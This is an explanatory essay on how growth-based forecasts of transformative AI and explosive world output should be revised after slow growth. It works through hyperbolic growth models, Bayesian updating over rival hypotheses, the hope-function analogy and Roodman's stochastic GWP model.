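# Revising growth-based timeline forecasts after a period of slow progress

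## What a growth forecast predicts, and what counts as falling behind it

A growth-based timeline forecast dates a future technology or economic change by extending a historical growth curve. The forecaster picks a quantity with a long record, fits a rule for how it grows, and works out when it will cross some threshold. In forecasts of transformative technology, the quantity is usually gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year, and the technology is usually artificial intelligence capable enough to change the growth rate of the whole economy. Many of these curves accelerate. When growth comes in below an accelerating curve, some forecasters delay the date at which they expect to reach the threshold and, in the same revision, give more weight to a sudden jump. The evidence can justify both changes, but they can also be a way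 to keep using a curve that has failed.

### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. For small rates, 70 divided by the percentage gives the doubling time in years, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and one growing at 3.5% doubles in 20.

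Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, and therefore a constant doubling time. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is the special case in which the rate rises with a power of output: growth rate = a × Y^B, where Y is output and a and B are positive constants. Each doubling of output divides the doubling time by 2^B. With B = 1 the doubling time halves each time, so if the first doubling takes 40 years, the next ones take 20, 10, 5 and so on. These times add up to 80 years, so the curve reaches infinity 80 years after the start.

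The three economies below all start at 100 and grow at 1.25% in the first year. In the middle column, the growth rate rises by the same amount each year (about 0.016 percentage points). In the last column, the growth rate rises in proportion to output.

| Year | Exponential | Superexponential, rate rising steadily | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 165 | 187 | 200 |
| 60 | 212 | 280 | 400 |
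| 70 | 240 | 352 | 800 |
| 75 | 255 | 396 | 1,600 |
| 80 | 272 | 448 | infinite |

For the first forty years the columns are hard to tell apart, especially in rough data. Nearly all the difference comes at the end.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic forecast must fail before the date when it reaches infinity. The best-known example dates from 1960, when the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and, tongue in cheek, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

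### The record since year 1

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the case for accelerating world output with a short list of doubling times. The figures below are from his *Hyperbolic growth*, with the equivalent annual growth rates added.

| Doubling ends | Years it took (rounded) | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.12% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
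| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |
| unfinished when he wrote | over 20 | under 3.5% |

The early entries rest on conjecture about ancient populations and living standards. The recent ones are lower than the usual statistics because Christiano chose a series by the economist Brad DeLong that leaves out an upward adjustment for new kinds of goods. The overall pattern is clear despite these problems, with doubling times falling from a thousand years to fifteen and then lengthening.

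People read the long fall in two ways. Christiano sees one hyperbolic curve that runs through the industrial revolution without a break. Others see a series of growth regimes, which are periods in which growth keeps to one typical rate or rule (the economist Robin Hanson calls them growth modes). They see the industrial revolution as a regime switch, a change from one regime to another that is fast relative to the old regime's doubling time. A slow half-century is a departure from the single hyperbolic curve but is normal within an exponential regime.

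Conventional statistics show growth peaking at the same time as in Christiano's list. World growth reached 6.6% in 1964, averaged 3.46% from 1961 to 2024, and was 2.9% in both 2023 and 2024, according to Trading Economics' *Full Year GDP Growth*. A commenter on Christiano's post thought the decline was unprecedented because annual growth had dropped from about 6% to about 3.5% over the three doublings of output after 1965, while every earlier span of three doublings had brought faster growth. This is a fair observation, but the list has only ten entries, so there are few earlier spans to compare.

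How sharp the slowdown looks also depends on how it is plotted. *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) plotted doubling times against the number of years before 2020, on logarithmic scales, and found a nearly straight line that broke around 1960. When a critic counted back from 2050 or 2100 instead, the last points bunched together closely enough for a straight line to pass roughly through them. The reply was that a chart by Christiano has the same break, even though its horizontal axis shows output instead of dates. The reply seems right to me that there was a slowdown, but the critic's plots are a reason not to judge its size from a chart.

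The latest official figures continue the slow stretch. The World Bank (2026) puts world growth at 2.9% in 2025 and forecasts 2.5% for 2026 and 2.8% for 2027, which would still be 0.4 percentage points below the average of the 2010s. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives higher figures, with 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1% for 2026 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Much of the gap arises because the IMF's headline figure weights countries by purchasing power, which gives fast-growing poorer countries a larger share, while the World Bank uses market exchange rates. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a separate table based on market exchange rates. Roodman's long GWP series also uses purchasing power, so 3.5% is the better figure to compare with it. Output doubles in 20 years at that rate, compared with 24 years at 2.9%.

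### From a curve to a date

A growth curve gives a timeline only once the forecaster chooses a threshold. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses the threshold of explosive growth, defined as gross world product (GWP) growing at least 30% a year, enough to double every 2.6 years. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to 20–30% a year, and gave it roughly a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

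A growth forecast gives a probability distribution over dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, and the tails are the very early and very late dates. The spread comes from the shocks of history, imprecise estimates of the growth curve, and doubt about whether it is the right curve. Roodman's model, for example, puts the median date of infinite GWP at 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range reflects only how precisely the data determine the median. The full spread of possible dates is wider, because shocks could make the event happen well before or after the median even if the estimate were exact. A forecaster who also doubts the model needs a still wider spread, with some probability that the event never happens.

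How far growth has fallen behind depends on which forecast it is compared with. Growth in 2025 was in line with a forecast of steady 3% growth, but steady growth falls further behind an accelerating forecast every year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that output fell well behind the hyperbolic trend over the twentieth century, and that the acceleration reversed in the last fifty years.

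How far growth has fallen behind a forecast also depends on which data points the forecast is fitted to. According to Davidson, GWP growth first passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A hyperbola through the last two points would have predicted 30% growth in the 1950s. Roodman's fit to the whole record reaches infinity almost a century later, so the same slow decades fall short of it by much less.

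Christiano's forecast is harder to test. He sketched a future in which output doubles in the ten years to 2035, then in five years, then in two. A ten-year doubling requires growth of about 7% a year, and growth of 3.1% in 2026 is well below that. But he also wrote that he had little idea whether the acceleration would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075, and one slow year is hardly evidence against 2075. An open starting date makes a forecast compatible with many slow years, but it also means the forecast predicts little about any of them. Christiano argued that extending forty slow years indefinitely is even more speculative. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concludes that the long-run record gives less reason to expect a growth explosion than people might suppose.

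A shortfall in the level of output is weaker evidence than a shortfall in its growth rate, because war or disease can leave the world a few percent poorer without changing the rule it grows by. Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*, lists the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine, inflation, high interest rates and conflict in the Middle East among the causes of what is on course to be the worst decade for growth since the 1960s. Shocks like these can explain a bad decade, but they don't explain well why growth failed to accelerate in the decades before it.

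### The vocabulary of revision

A forecaster revises by comparing hypotheses. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before taking an observation into account, and the posterior is its probability after. The likelihood is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. Suppose someone thinks continued acceleration and steady growth are equally probable, and then a slow decade follows. If the chance of such a decade was 10% under acceleration and 50% under steady growth, the odds of acceleration to steady growth move from 1:1 to 1:5, and the probability of acceleration drops from 50% to about 17%.

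The hazard is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Some models define the hazard per doubling of output instead. With a constant hazard of 2% a year, the event is unlikely in any particular year, but it has a 40% chance of happening within 25 years and a median wait of 34 years.

A heavy-tailed distribution gives extreme values far more weight than a normal or exponential distribution. Two forecasters might both expect a median wait of 30 years. The first assumes a constant hazard, which gives a 0.1% chance of still waiting after 300 years. The second uses a heavy-tailed curve on which the chance of still waiting after t years is 30/(30 + t), which gives a 9% chance at 300 years. On the second curve, the hazard also falls as the wait goes on, from 3.2% in the first year to 1.6% after thirty years.

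The tails of the distribution matter for growth rates too. In a survey Davidson cites, economists expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year to 2100, and each gave at least a 90% chance that the rate would be below 5%. Normal distributions fit their answers well and imply that the chance of explosive growth is far below 1%. But the survey didn't ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance, so this very low figure depends as much on the shape of the fitted curve as on the economists' answers.

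### Three meanings of "a sudden jump is now more likely"

After some slow years, a forecaster may say that a sudden switch to a faster regime has become more likely. This could mean that a switch has a higher chance of happening by a given date, such as 2100. It could instead mean that the hazard is higher, so that a switch is more likely in any one year than the forecaster used to think. Or it could mean that a larger fraction of the remaining ways the world could reach the threshold now involves a switch.

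Slow growth can be evidence against one route to explosive growth without being evidence against another. In an invented example, a forecaster in 2026 gives a regime switch a hazard of 0.3% a year and assumes that any switch would lead to explosive growth before 2100. The forecaster also gives a 40% chance that gradual acceleration produces explosive growth by 2100 without a switch. Ten years of slow growth then count heavily against gradual acceleration but provide no evidence about switches.

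| | In 2026 | In 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of a switch, per year | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Chance of a switch by 2100 | 20% | 17.5% |
| Chance of gradual acceleration alone by 2100 | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of explosive growth by 2100 | 60% | 27.5% |
| Share of that chance running through a switch | 33% | 64% |

The median date has moved from before 2100 to after it, and the share that depends on a switch has nearly doubled. The hazard of a switch has not changed, but a switch by 2100 is slightly less likely because ten fewer years remain. The share rose only because the probability of the alternative fell by a larger proportion.

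Even with a higher hazard, the chance of a switch by a fixed date may be lower, because fewer years remain. If the forecaster reached 2070 without a switch and then doubled the hazard to 0.6% a year, the remaining thirty years would give a 16.5% chance by 2100, still below the original 20%. Doubling the hazard would also take evidence about switches themselves, such as signs that a technology able to start one is close, or a reason to think that slow growth tends to come before a switch.

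## Why slow years can delay the median date and still favour a sudden jump

In the invented forecast for 2026 and 2036, gradual acceleration and a regime switch could both happen in the same world, so slow growth counted against gradual acceleration without changing the hazard of a regime switch. Forecasters can instead assume that only one of three accounts is right: growth accelerates smoothly, stays slow until a sudden jump, or never speeds up again. Any probability taken from gradual acceleration must then go to the other two. A jump in the next twenty years can therefore become more likely even with no direct evidence about jumps.

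### Updating a mixture of hypotheses

A forecaster who spreads probability over several rival hypotheses has a mixture, and the overall forecast is the average of their separate forecasts, weighted by how probable each hypothesis is. Bayes' rule gives the new weights after an observation:

new weight = old weight × likelihood ÷ average likelihood

The average likelihood is the sum of each hypothesis's likelihood multiplied by its old weight. It is also the overall probability that the forecaster gave to the observation beforehand. A hypothesis gains weight exactly when its likelihood is above this average, so it can gain weight even if it predicted the observation poorly. For example, a likelihood of 0.2 is enough if the average is 0.1.

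Biologists use the same formula for natural selection. Harper (2009) points out in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* that a type's share of a population grows when its fitness is above the population's mean, and that likelihood takes the place of fitness in Bayes' rule. Shalizi (2009) adds in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* that updating is like selection without variation, because it shifts weight among existing hypotheses and never produces a new one.

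### Twenty slow years, worked through

Suppose a forecaster starts with these three hypotheses.

- Gradual acceleration has a prior of 50%. Growth speeds up smoothly and reaches the forecaster's threshold, such as explosive growth, in year 40.
- A jump has a prior of 30%. Growth stays slow until a regime switch carries it past the threshold at once, and the hazard of the switch is 2% a year.
- No acceleration has a prior of 20%. Growth stays slow for good.

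Growth then stays slow for twenty years. Under gradual acceleration, the probability of this was 10%, since a run of bad shocks might have hidden the early speeding-up. Under the jump hypothesis, growth stays slow only if no jump happens. The chance of no jump is 0.98 each year, so the probability of twenty slow years was 0.98^20, or 66.8%. With no acceleration, twenty slow years were certain.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
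|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual acceleration | 50% | 0.10 | 0.050 | 11.1% |
| Jump | 30% | 0.668 | 0.200 | 44.5% |
| No acceleration | 20% | 1 | 0.200 | 44.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.450 | 100% |

The average likelihood of the slow years across the hypotheses is 0.45. Their likelihood under the jump hypothesis is higher than this average, so the probability of a jump rises by half, even though the slow years were less likely under a jump than under no acceleration.

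At the start, the median date is year 40. The chance of having reached the threshold is 16% just before then, all of it from an early jump, and gradual acceleration raises it to 67% in year 40. After twenty slow years, gradual acceleration will presumably miss year 40. If it still arrives before year 123, the median is about year 123. The acceleration contributes 11.1%, and the other 38.9% has to come from a jump, which at 2% a year takes until year 123. If the acceleration arrives later, the median is whenever it arrives. If it never arrives, there is no median date, because a jump has only a 44.5% chance of ever happening.

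Even with the assumption, the median date is sensitive to the prior. The forecaster's probability that the economy ever reaches the threshold has fallen from 80% to 55.6%, and a median date exists only if that probability is above half. Moving five percentage points of the prior from the jump to no acceleration would have put it below half.

The chance of a jump changes by different amounts, and even in different directions, depending on the period.

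| Chance of a jump | Seen from year 0 | Seen from year 20, after slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| In the next year | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| In the next twenty years | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| By year 40 | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| By year 100 | 26.0% | 35.6% |
| Ever | 30.0% | 44.5% |

A jump is now less likely by any fixed deadline before about year 46, and more likely by any later one. For the earlier deadlines, losing twenty years in which a jump could have happened matters more than the added weight on the jump hypothesis. The hazard under that hypothesis is still 2% a year, so the forecaster's overall hazard of a jump rises from 0.6% to 0.9% a year only because the hypothesis is now more probable.

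The probability of no acceleration rose from 20% to 44.4%, and its odds against a jump moved from 2:3 to even. A forecaster who reported only the later median and the more likely jump would leave out this change, which is the largest. Twenty slow years favour permanent slow growth over a jump, as well as a jump over gradual acceleration.

### When the missing jump counts against a jump

A hypothesis that makes a jump likely each year should lose credibility when no jump happens. The slow years count against the jump hypothesis when its likelihood is below the prior-weighted average for its two rivals, which is (0.050 + 0.200) ÷ 0.70, or 0.357. A hazard of 5.0% a year gives a 0.357 chance of twenty years without a jump, so the hypothesis loses credibility if the hazard is higher than that. The next table keeps everything else in the example the same, including the assumption that delayed acceleration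 arrives before the new median.

| Hazard of a jump, per year | Likelihood of twenty slow years | Jump's weight afterwards (prior 30%) | Median date afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.90 | 52.1% | year 319 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 49.5% | year 183 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 44.5% | year 123 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 30.1% | none |
| 10% | 0.12 | 12.7% | none |

The jump hypotheses that gain the most weight are those with the most distant jumps. At a hazard of 0.5%, the jump hypothesis ends up with over half the weight, but the chance of a jump in the next twenty years rises only from 2.9% to 5.0%. A gain for the jump hypothesis is therefore a poor reason to expect a jump soon. Above a hazard of about 3.4%, the hypothesis of no acceleration ends up with more than half the weight, so there is no longer a median date.

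The jump's gain is also temporary, because it comes from the weight that gradual acceleration loses. Suppose another twenty slow years follow, again with a 10% chance under gradual acceleration. Little weight is left on that hypothesis, so the average likelihood of this second spell is 0.75. The jump's likelihood of 0.668 is now below average, so its weight falls from 44.5% to 39.5%, while the weight on no acceleration rises to 59%. A forecaster who keeps raising the probability of a jump after every slow decade, indefinitely, is therefore not following this calculation.

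The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.10, which assumes that gradual acceleration was due within the twenty years and that shocks rarely hide it for so long. Heavy-tailed shocks would raise the figure by making long slow spells more common, and an open starting date would raise it further. If Christiano's three possible dates in *Hyperbolic growth* (2025, 2045 and 2075) are equally likely, a slow spell from 2025 to 2045 has a 70% chance under gradual acceleration, because it has a 10% chance if acceleration was due in 2025 and is certain if acceleration was due later. With 0.70 in place of 0.10, the slow spell lowers the jump's weight from 30% to 27%. Twenty slow years are therefore a reason to move towards a jump for someone who expected acceleration on a definite schedule, but not for someone who accepts Christiano's range of dates.

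### The hope function

Repeated failure in a search can make the next attempt more likely to succeed while making the search as a whole less likely to succeed. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) illustrate this in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* with a desk that has eight drawers. There is an 80% chance that a letter is in the desk, and if it is, each drawer is equally likely to hold it. As someone opens the drawers one by one and finds them empty, the letter becomes less likely to be in the desk but more likely to be in the next drawer.

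One student found an easy way to see the answer. Think of ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers and two of them elsewhere. After four empty drawers, six places remain. Four are drawers, so the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 4/6, or 67%. The next drawer is one place in six, so its chance has risen from 10% to 17%. In general, with n drawers and a starting probability L that the letter is in the desk, after i empty drawers the chances are:

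- in the desk: L(n − i) ÷ (n − iL)
- in the next drawer: L ÷ (n − iL)

The psychologist Ruma Falk and her co-authors give an everyday example. A dean had told a geneticist that he might call between 10 and 11 a.m. While he waited, the geneticist was putting bottles of flies to sleep and examining them, and any interruption would let the flies wake and escape. By 10:30 he correctly thought it less likely that the dean would call at all, but he was also right to be more nervous about starting each new bottle.

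A jump with a constant hazard is closer to another search that Falk and colleagues consider, in which an absent-minded professor forgets which drawers she has opened and may look in the same one again. Her chance of success falls on both measures, so slow years in the growth example are not equivalent to the empty drawers in the earlier search.

| Failed looks | Methodical: letter in desk | Methodical: found on next look | Forgetful: letter in desk | Forgetful: found on next look |
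|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 78% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 7.6% |

Years without a jump work like the professor's looks. Under a constant hazard, the jump is not confined to a limited set of years, so a slow year does not make it more likely in the years that remain. If the worked example left out gradual acceleration, the forecaster would start with 60% on a jump and 40% on no acceleration. Twenty slow years would then lower the weight on a jump to 50%, and the chance of one in the next twenty years would fall from 20% to 17%. In the full example, the jump gained probability only because the slow years counted against gradual acceleration.

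An editor's note to the online transcript of the chapter by Falk and colleagues quotes a forecast that works like the forgetful search. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon imagined that a coin of unknown bias is tossed each year to decide whether AI arrives. Going 56 years without AI would have a 0.3% chance if the coin came up "AI" in 10% of years, but would be unsurprising if it did so in 1% of years or far fewer. The wait is strong evidence against high hazards but almost no evidence about which low hazard is right, so a forecaster who is unsure of the hazard should lower their estimate as the wait goes on.

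The analogy with a methodical search would apply to growth only if the forecaster had reason to think that a jump must come within a fixed window or not at all. If a jump were equally likely in each of the next eight decades, each decade without one would raise the chance of one in the next. A physical or demographic deadline might justify such a window, but a round date such as 2100 does not, because it only marks where the forecast ends.

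People find these updates hard to do unaided. Of 61 students who answered desk and bus-stop versions of the problem, 12 got both directions right, and none worked out a correct set of numbers. In about two-thirds of the answers, students kept one of the starting figures fixed. Some kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% and divided it among the remaining drawers, which makes the last drawer 80% likely to hold the letter instead of 33%.

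Forecasters can make the same mistake with growth. If the forecaster in the worked example lowered gradual acceleration to 11% but kept the overall chance of reaching the threshold at 80%, a jump would get the remaining 69%. Its correct weight is 44.5%. The jump would gain the extra 24.5 points because the forecaster refused to raise the probability of no acceleration. Forecasters can rescue a failed forecast this way while appearing to update it.

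### Could any growth record count against a jump?

An obvious objection is that no outcome seems able to count against the jump hypothesis, since slow growth supports it and a jump would confirm it.

The answer is a rule of probability that LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* also lists as the law of total expectation. Before an observation, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the prior. If one outcome would raise the probability of a hypothesis, another outcome must lower it. The forecaster in the example gave twenty slow years a 45% chance, and they raised the jump's weight from 30% to 44.5%. The other 55% must therefore have been able to lower it:

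0.30 = 0.45 × 0.445 + 0.55 × 0.181

If the years had not been slow, the weight on a jump would have fallen to about 18%. This figure is an average over two cases, since growth could have sped up either gradually or in a jump.

| Next twenty years | Chance beforehand | Jump's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays slow | 45% | 44.5% |
| Growth accelerates gradually | 45% | 0% |
| A jump happens | 10% | 100% |

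So the forecaster began with a 45% chance of having to abandon the jump hypothesis altogether. (The weight drops all the way to zero because this version of the hypothesis rules out any gradual acceleration. A looser version would keep some.)

The reply works only if the jump hypothesis predicted slow growth until the jump. If its supporters would have considered moderate or brisk growth equally likely, they have to divide the 0.668 equally among the three outcomes, which leaves 0.22 for slow growth. That is below the average across the hypotheses, so the jump's weight falls from 30% to 21%. If supporters avoid this penalty by deciding afterwards that they had expected slow growth all along, the objection applies to them. The best protection is to write down the likelihoods before the growth figures come in.

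### Priors and missing hypotheses

Whether slow years make a jump more or less likely can depend on the forecaster's priors. If the jump still starts at 30%, but gradual acceleration starts at 20% and no acceleration at 50%, the same twenty slow years lower the probability of a jump to 28%. With a 30% prior on the jump and these likelihoods, that probability rises only if the prior on gradual acceleration is more than about 26%. Two forecasters who agree on every likelihood can therefore move in opposite directions because one put a higher prior on gradual acceleration.

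Bayesians disagree about where priors should come from, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. One practical approach is to build them from a few broad facts. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It uses the time spent trying to develop AGI, the number of researchers, the computing power they have used, and the fact that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020. By the report's own account, its "prior" is strictly a posterior, because it already takes those years of failure into account. Updating it again on the same years would count them twice.

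A harder problem is that the list of hypotheses may not include the true one. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that however many models statisticians think of, there are always others that they have missed and could not have ruled out in advance. When every hypothesis on the list is wrong, updating still divides all the probability among them, and most of it tends to go to those that best approximate the data, which may still be wrong about what the forecaster wants to know. In the worked example, dividing all three likelihoods by a hundred would leave the posteriors unchanged, even though the forecaster would then have given the observed growth less than a 1% chance.

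Gelman and Shalizi point out that adding "something else" to the list can change the other posteriors substantially, depending on its likelihood. Nobody can calculate that likelihood, because the hypothesis has no content. In the example, suppose "something else" has a prior of 10% and the other priors shrink in proportion. If slow years were impossible under "something else", the jump would end at 44.5%, as before. If they were certain, the jump would end at 36% and "something else" at 20%. There would then be a median date only if some of the unnamed possibilities also led to the threshold.

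The proposed remedy is to check the model against the data even before a rival model is available. Physicists knew that Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. For growth, this means simulating many histories from the fitted mixture and seeing whether they resemble the real one. The three hypotheses in the example would do badly, because under each of them growth either holds steady or speeds up, whereas world growth has slowed since the 1960s.

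Some explanations for a decline already exist. Davidson's growth report for Open Philanthropy found stagnation highly plausible, as well as explosive growth. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years while growth in income per person has stayed constant, which suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and so will income. Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, finds it plausible that the industrial revolution was a regime switch, which could have happened once without another following.

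If the forecaster had given stagnation a 10% weight from the start, taken from gradual acceleration, the sudden jump's weight after twenty slow years would be 37% instead of 44.5%. This assumes that slow years are certain under stagnation.

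## A hyperbolic growth model with random shocks, and how its date has slipped

The likelihoods in the example of the twenty slow years were assumptions, but a forecaster can calculate them by fitting a model with random shocks to the historical record. The best-developed model of this kind builds on a 1960 forecast that included no shocks and whose predicted date has just passed.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

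Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, began with an idea about cooperation. In most species crowding slows growth, because individuals compete for food. People can talk to one another and pool what they learn, so the three supposed that a larger human population would grow faster. They fitted the hyperbolic rule to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years, and the power B came out almost exactly at 1. Their curve was

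population = 179 billion ÷ (years left)^0.99

The curve's end date is 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The three also thought the date was becoming more certain. They wrote that, using the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

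For three decades the world had more people than the curve predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*, a 1975 article on whether doomsday was on target and a 1987 article that found population still above the curve. The actual figures below come from Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

| Year | Curve of 1960 (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
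|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 |

In the 1970s and 1980s the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The historian Alan MacEachern estimates that population fell behind the curve in about 1993, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms puts population still ahead in 1994. The difference matters little, because the curve and Roodman's series are within 1% of each other in both years.

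The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and by 1976 population was growing at 1.7% a year when the curve required 1.9%. Anyone comparing growth rates could have seen the forecast failing more than fifteen years before population fell below the curve. The slowdown took longer to show in the population level because population was already ahead of the curve by 1970.

By 2019 the curve required growth of almost 13% a year, but the actual rate was 1.1%. As more children survived, families had fewer children, and the global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. The United Nations projects a peak of 10.3 billion people in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

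### Adding shocks to the curve

Roodman wrote his paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026, with data that end in 2019. It applies the hyperbolic rule to GWP and adds two terms. Informally,

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + shock

Here Y is output, s and B are constants, and the shock is random. The constant δ is a steady rate of depreciation when it is negative.

The first term represents reinvestment. To show why reinvestment speeds up growth, Roodman describes an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In standard growth models, growth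 does not accelerate this way because technology is assumed to improve at a fixed rate, whatever the economy produces.

The exact version of the model is a stochastic differential equation, which describes how output changes over an instant:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The term dW is the step of a continuous random walk, and σ sets the size of the shocks. A shock changes the level of output, which determines later growth, so one plague can delay a takeoff by centuries. Continuous time also suits the data, since the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine.

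Few equations of this kind have an exact solution. This one does, thanks to a change of variable, X = Y^(−B). As output grows, X shrinks, and infinite output corresponds to X = 0. Without shocks or depreciation, X falls by the same amount every year, so the hyperbola becomes a straight line heading for zero. With them, the equation becomes

dX = (bX + c) dt + √(2aX) dW

where a, b and c are combinations of the original constants. The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and economists later used it to model interest rates. The date of the explosion is now the date when a randomly drifting quantity first reaches zero, and its probability distribution has an exact formula.

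The change of variable works only if shocks grow with output in one particular way, and Roodman warns that this may misstate how random history has been. The model also applies a single rule to the whole record, with no second growth regime to switch to. Its shocks accumulate continuously, so output can climb very steeply but cannot jump. Slow growth can therefore move the model's dates, but it cannot make a regime switch more likely, because the model assigns a switch zero probability.

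### What the fit to history gives

The preferred data series starts in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion, which is four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion (both in 1990 dollars). Roodman chose the constants that make each observation most probable given the one before it, and gave the most ancient figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. In tests on simulated histories with a known B, this method's estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the method the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993.

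The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. Depreciation is too small to distinguish from zero. Starting from output in 2019, the median year of explosion, when output reaches infinity, is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. The curve passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth six or seven years earlier, around 2040.

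Even if the estimates were exact, the random shocks would make the date of the explosion uncertain, with a 90% chance that it falls between 2039 and 2059. In the fitted model, the chance that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69, assuming the equation is correct.

The medians vary with the data.

| Series | B | Median year | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
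| The same, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| The same, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |

Using annual figures instead of decade ones delays the preferred date by 26 years, to 2073, a shift of over three times the preferred date's standard error. Roodman uses decade figures because annual ones contain business cycles. Output tends to grow slowly after a boom and quickly after a slump, so high output appears to slow growth, which lowers the estimate of B. The argument is reasonable, but Roodman only mildly prefers the decade version, and the 2073 date comes from the same model.

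Errors in the ancient data matter less. Lowering every figure by its estimated uncertainty moves the median to 2050, and raising every figure by the same amount moves it to 2043. That uncertainty is very large for 10,000 BCE and about 1% for today. The population date of 2175 reflects the fall in birth rates. The model works poorly for output per person. The fit to that series gives a median of 2028, but a typical simulated history that starts in 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE.

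A statistical test firmly rejects purely exponential growth in favour of the accelerating model, but the exponential alternative is a single trend lasting twelve thousand years, which almost nobody believes in. The test does not compare the accelerating model with a series of exponential regimes, so it is no evidence against the view that growth speeds up through occasional switches to a faster regime.

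### Why the expected output is infinite

In the model, future output has a finite median for any year before the explosion becomes more likely than not, but it never has a finite average. This is because output is X^(−1/B), so when X is close to zero, a tiny fall in X raises output enormously. The fitted distribution of X has positive density all the way down to zero, and the chance that X is below a very small value is proportional to that value. The chance that output exceeds a very high level y is therefore proportional to y^(−B).

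With B at 0.55, each tenfold range of levels is 28% as likely as the one below it, but its values are ten times as large, so it adds 2.8 times as much to the average. The average is therefore infinite even without the histories that have already reached infinity, which would make it infinite by themselves.

Roodman has described his view of growth as "black swan-style", after the term for rare events with extreme consequences. If a forecaster combines a conventional prediction of stagnation with even a small weight on this model, the combined forecast also has an infinite average and much fatter tails. A weight of 1% barely moves the median but gives a chance of almost 1% that output explodes by 2100.

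This is a good argument against planning for the median alone, but it doesn't help in revising a forecast. Slow years can change the weight but never bring it to zero, and the average would still be infinite at a weight of one in a million. Any physical limit on output would make the average finite, but the average would then depend mostly on where the forecaster set the limit.

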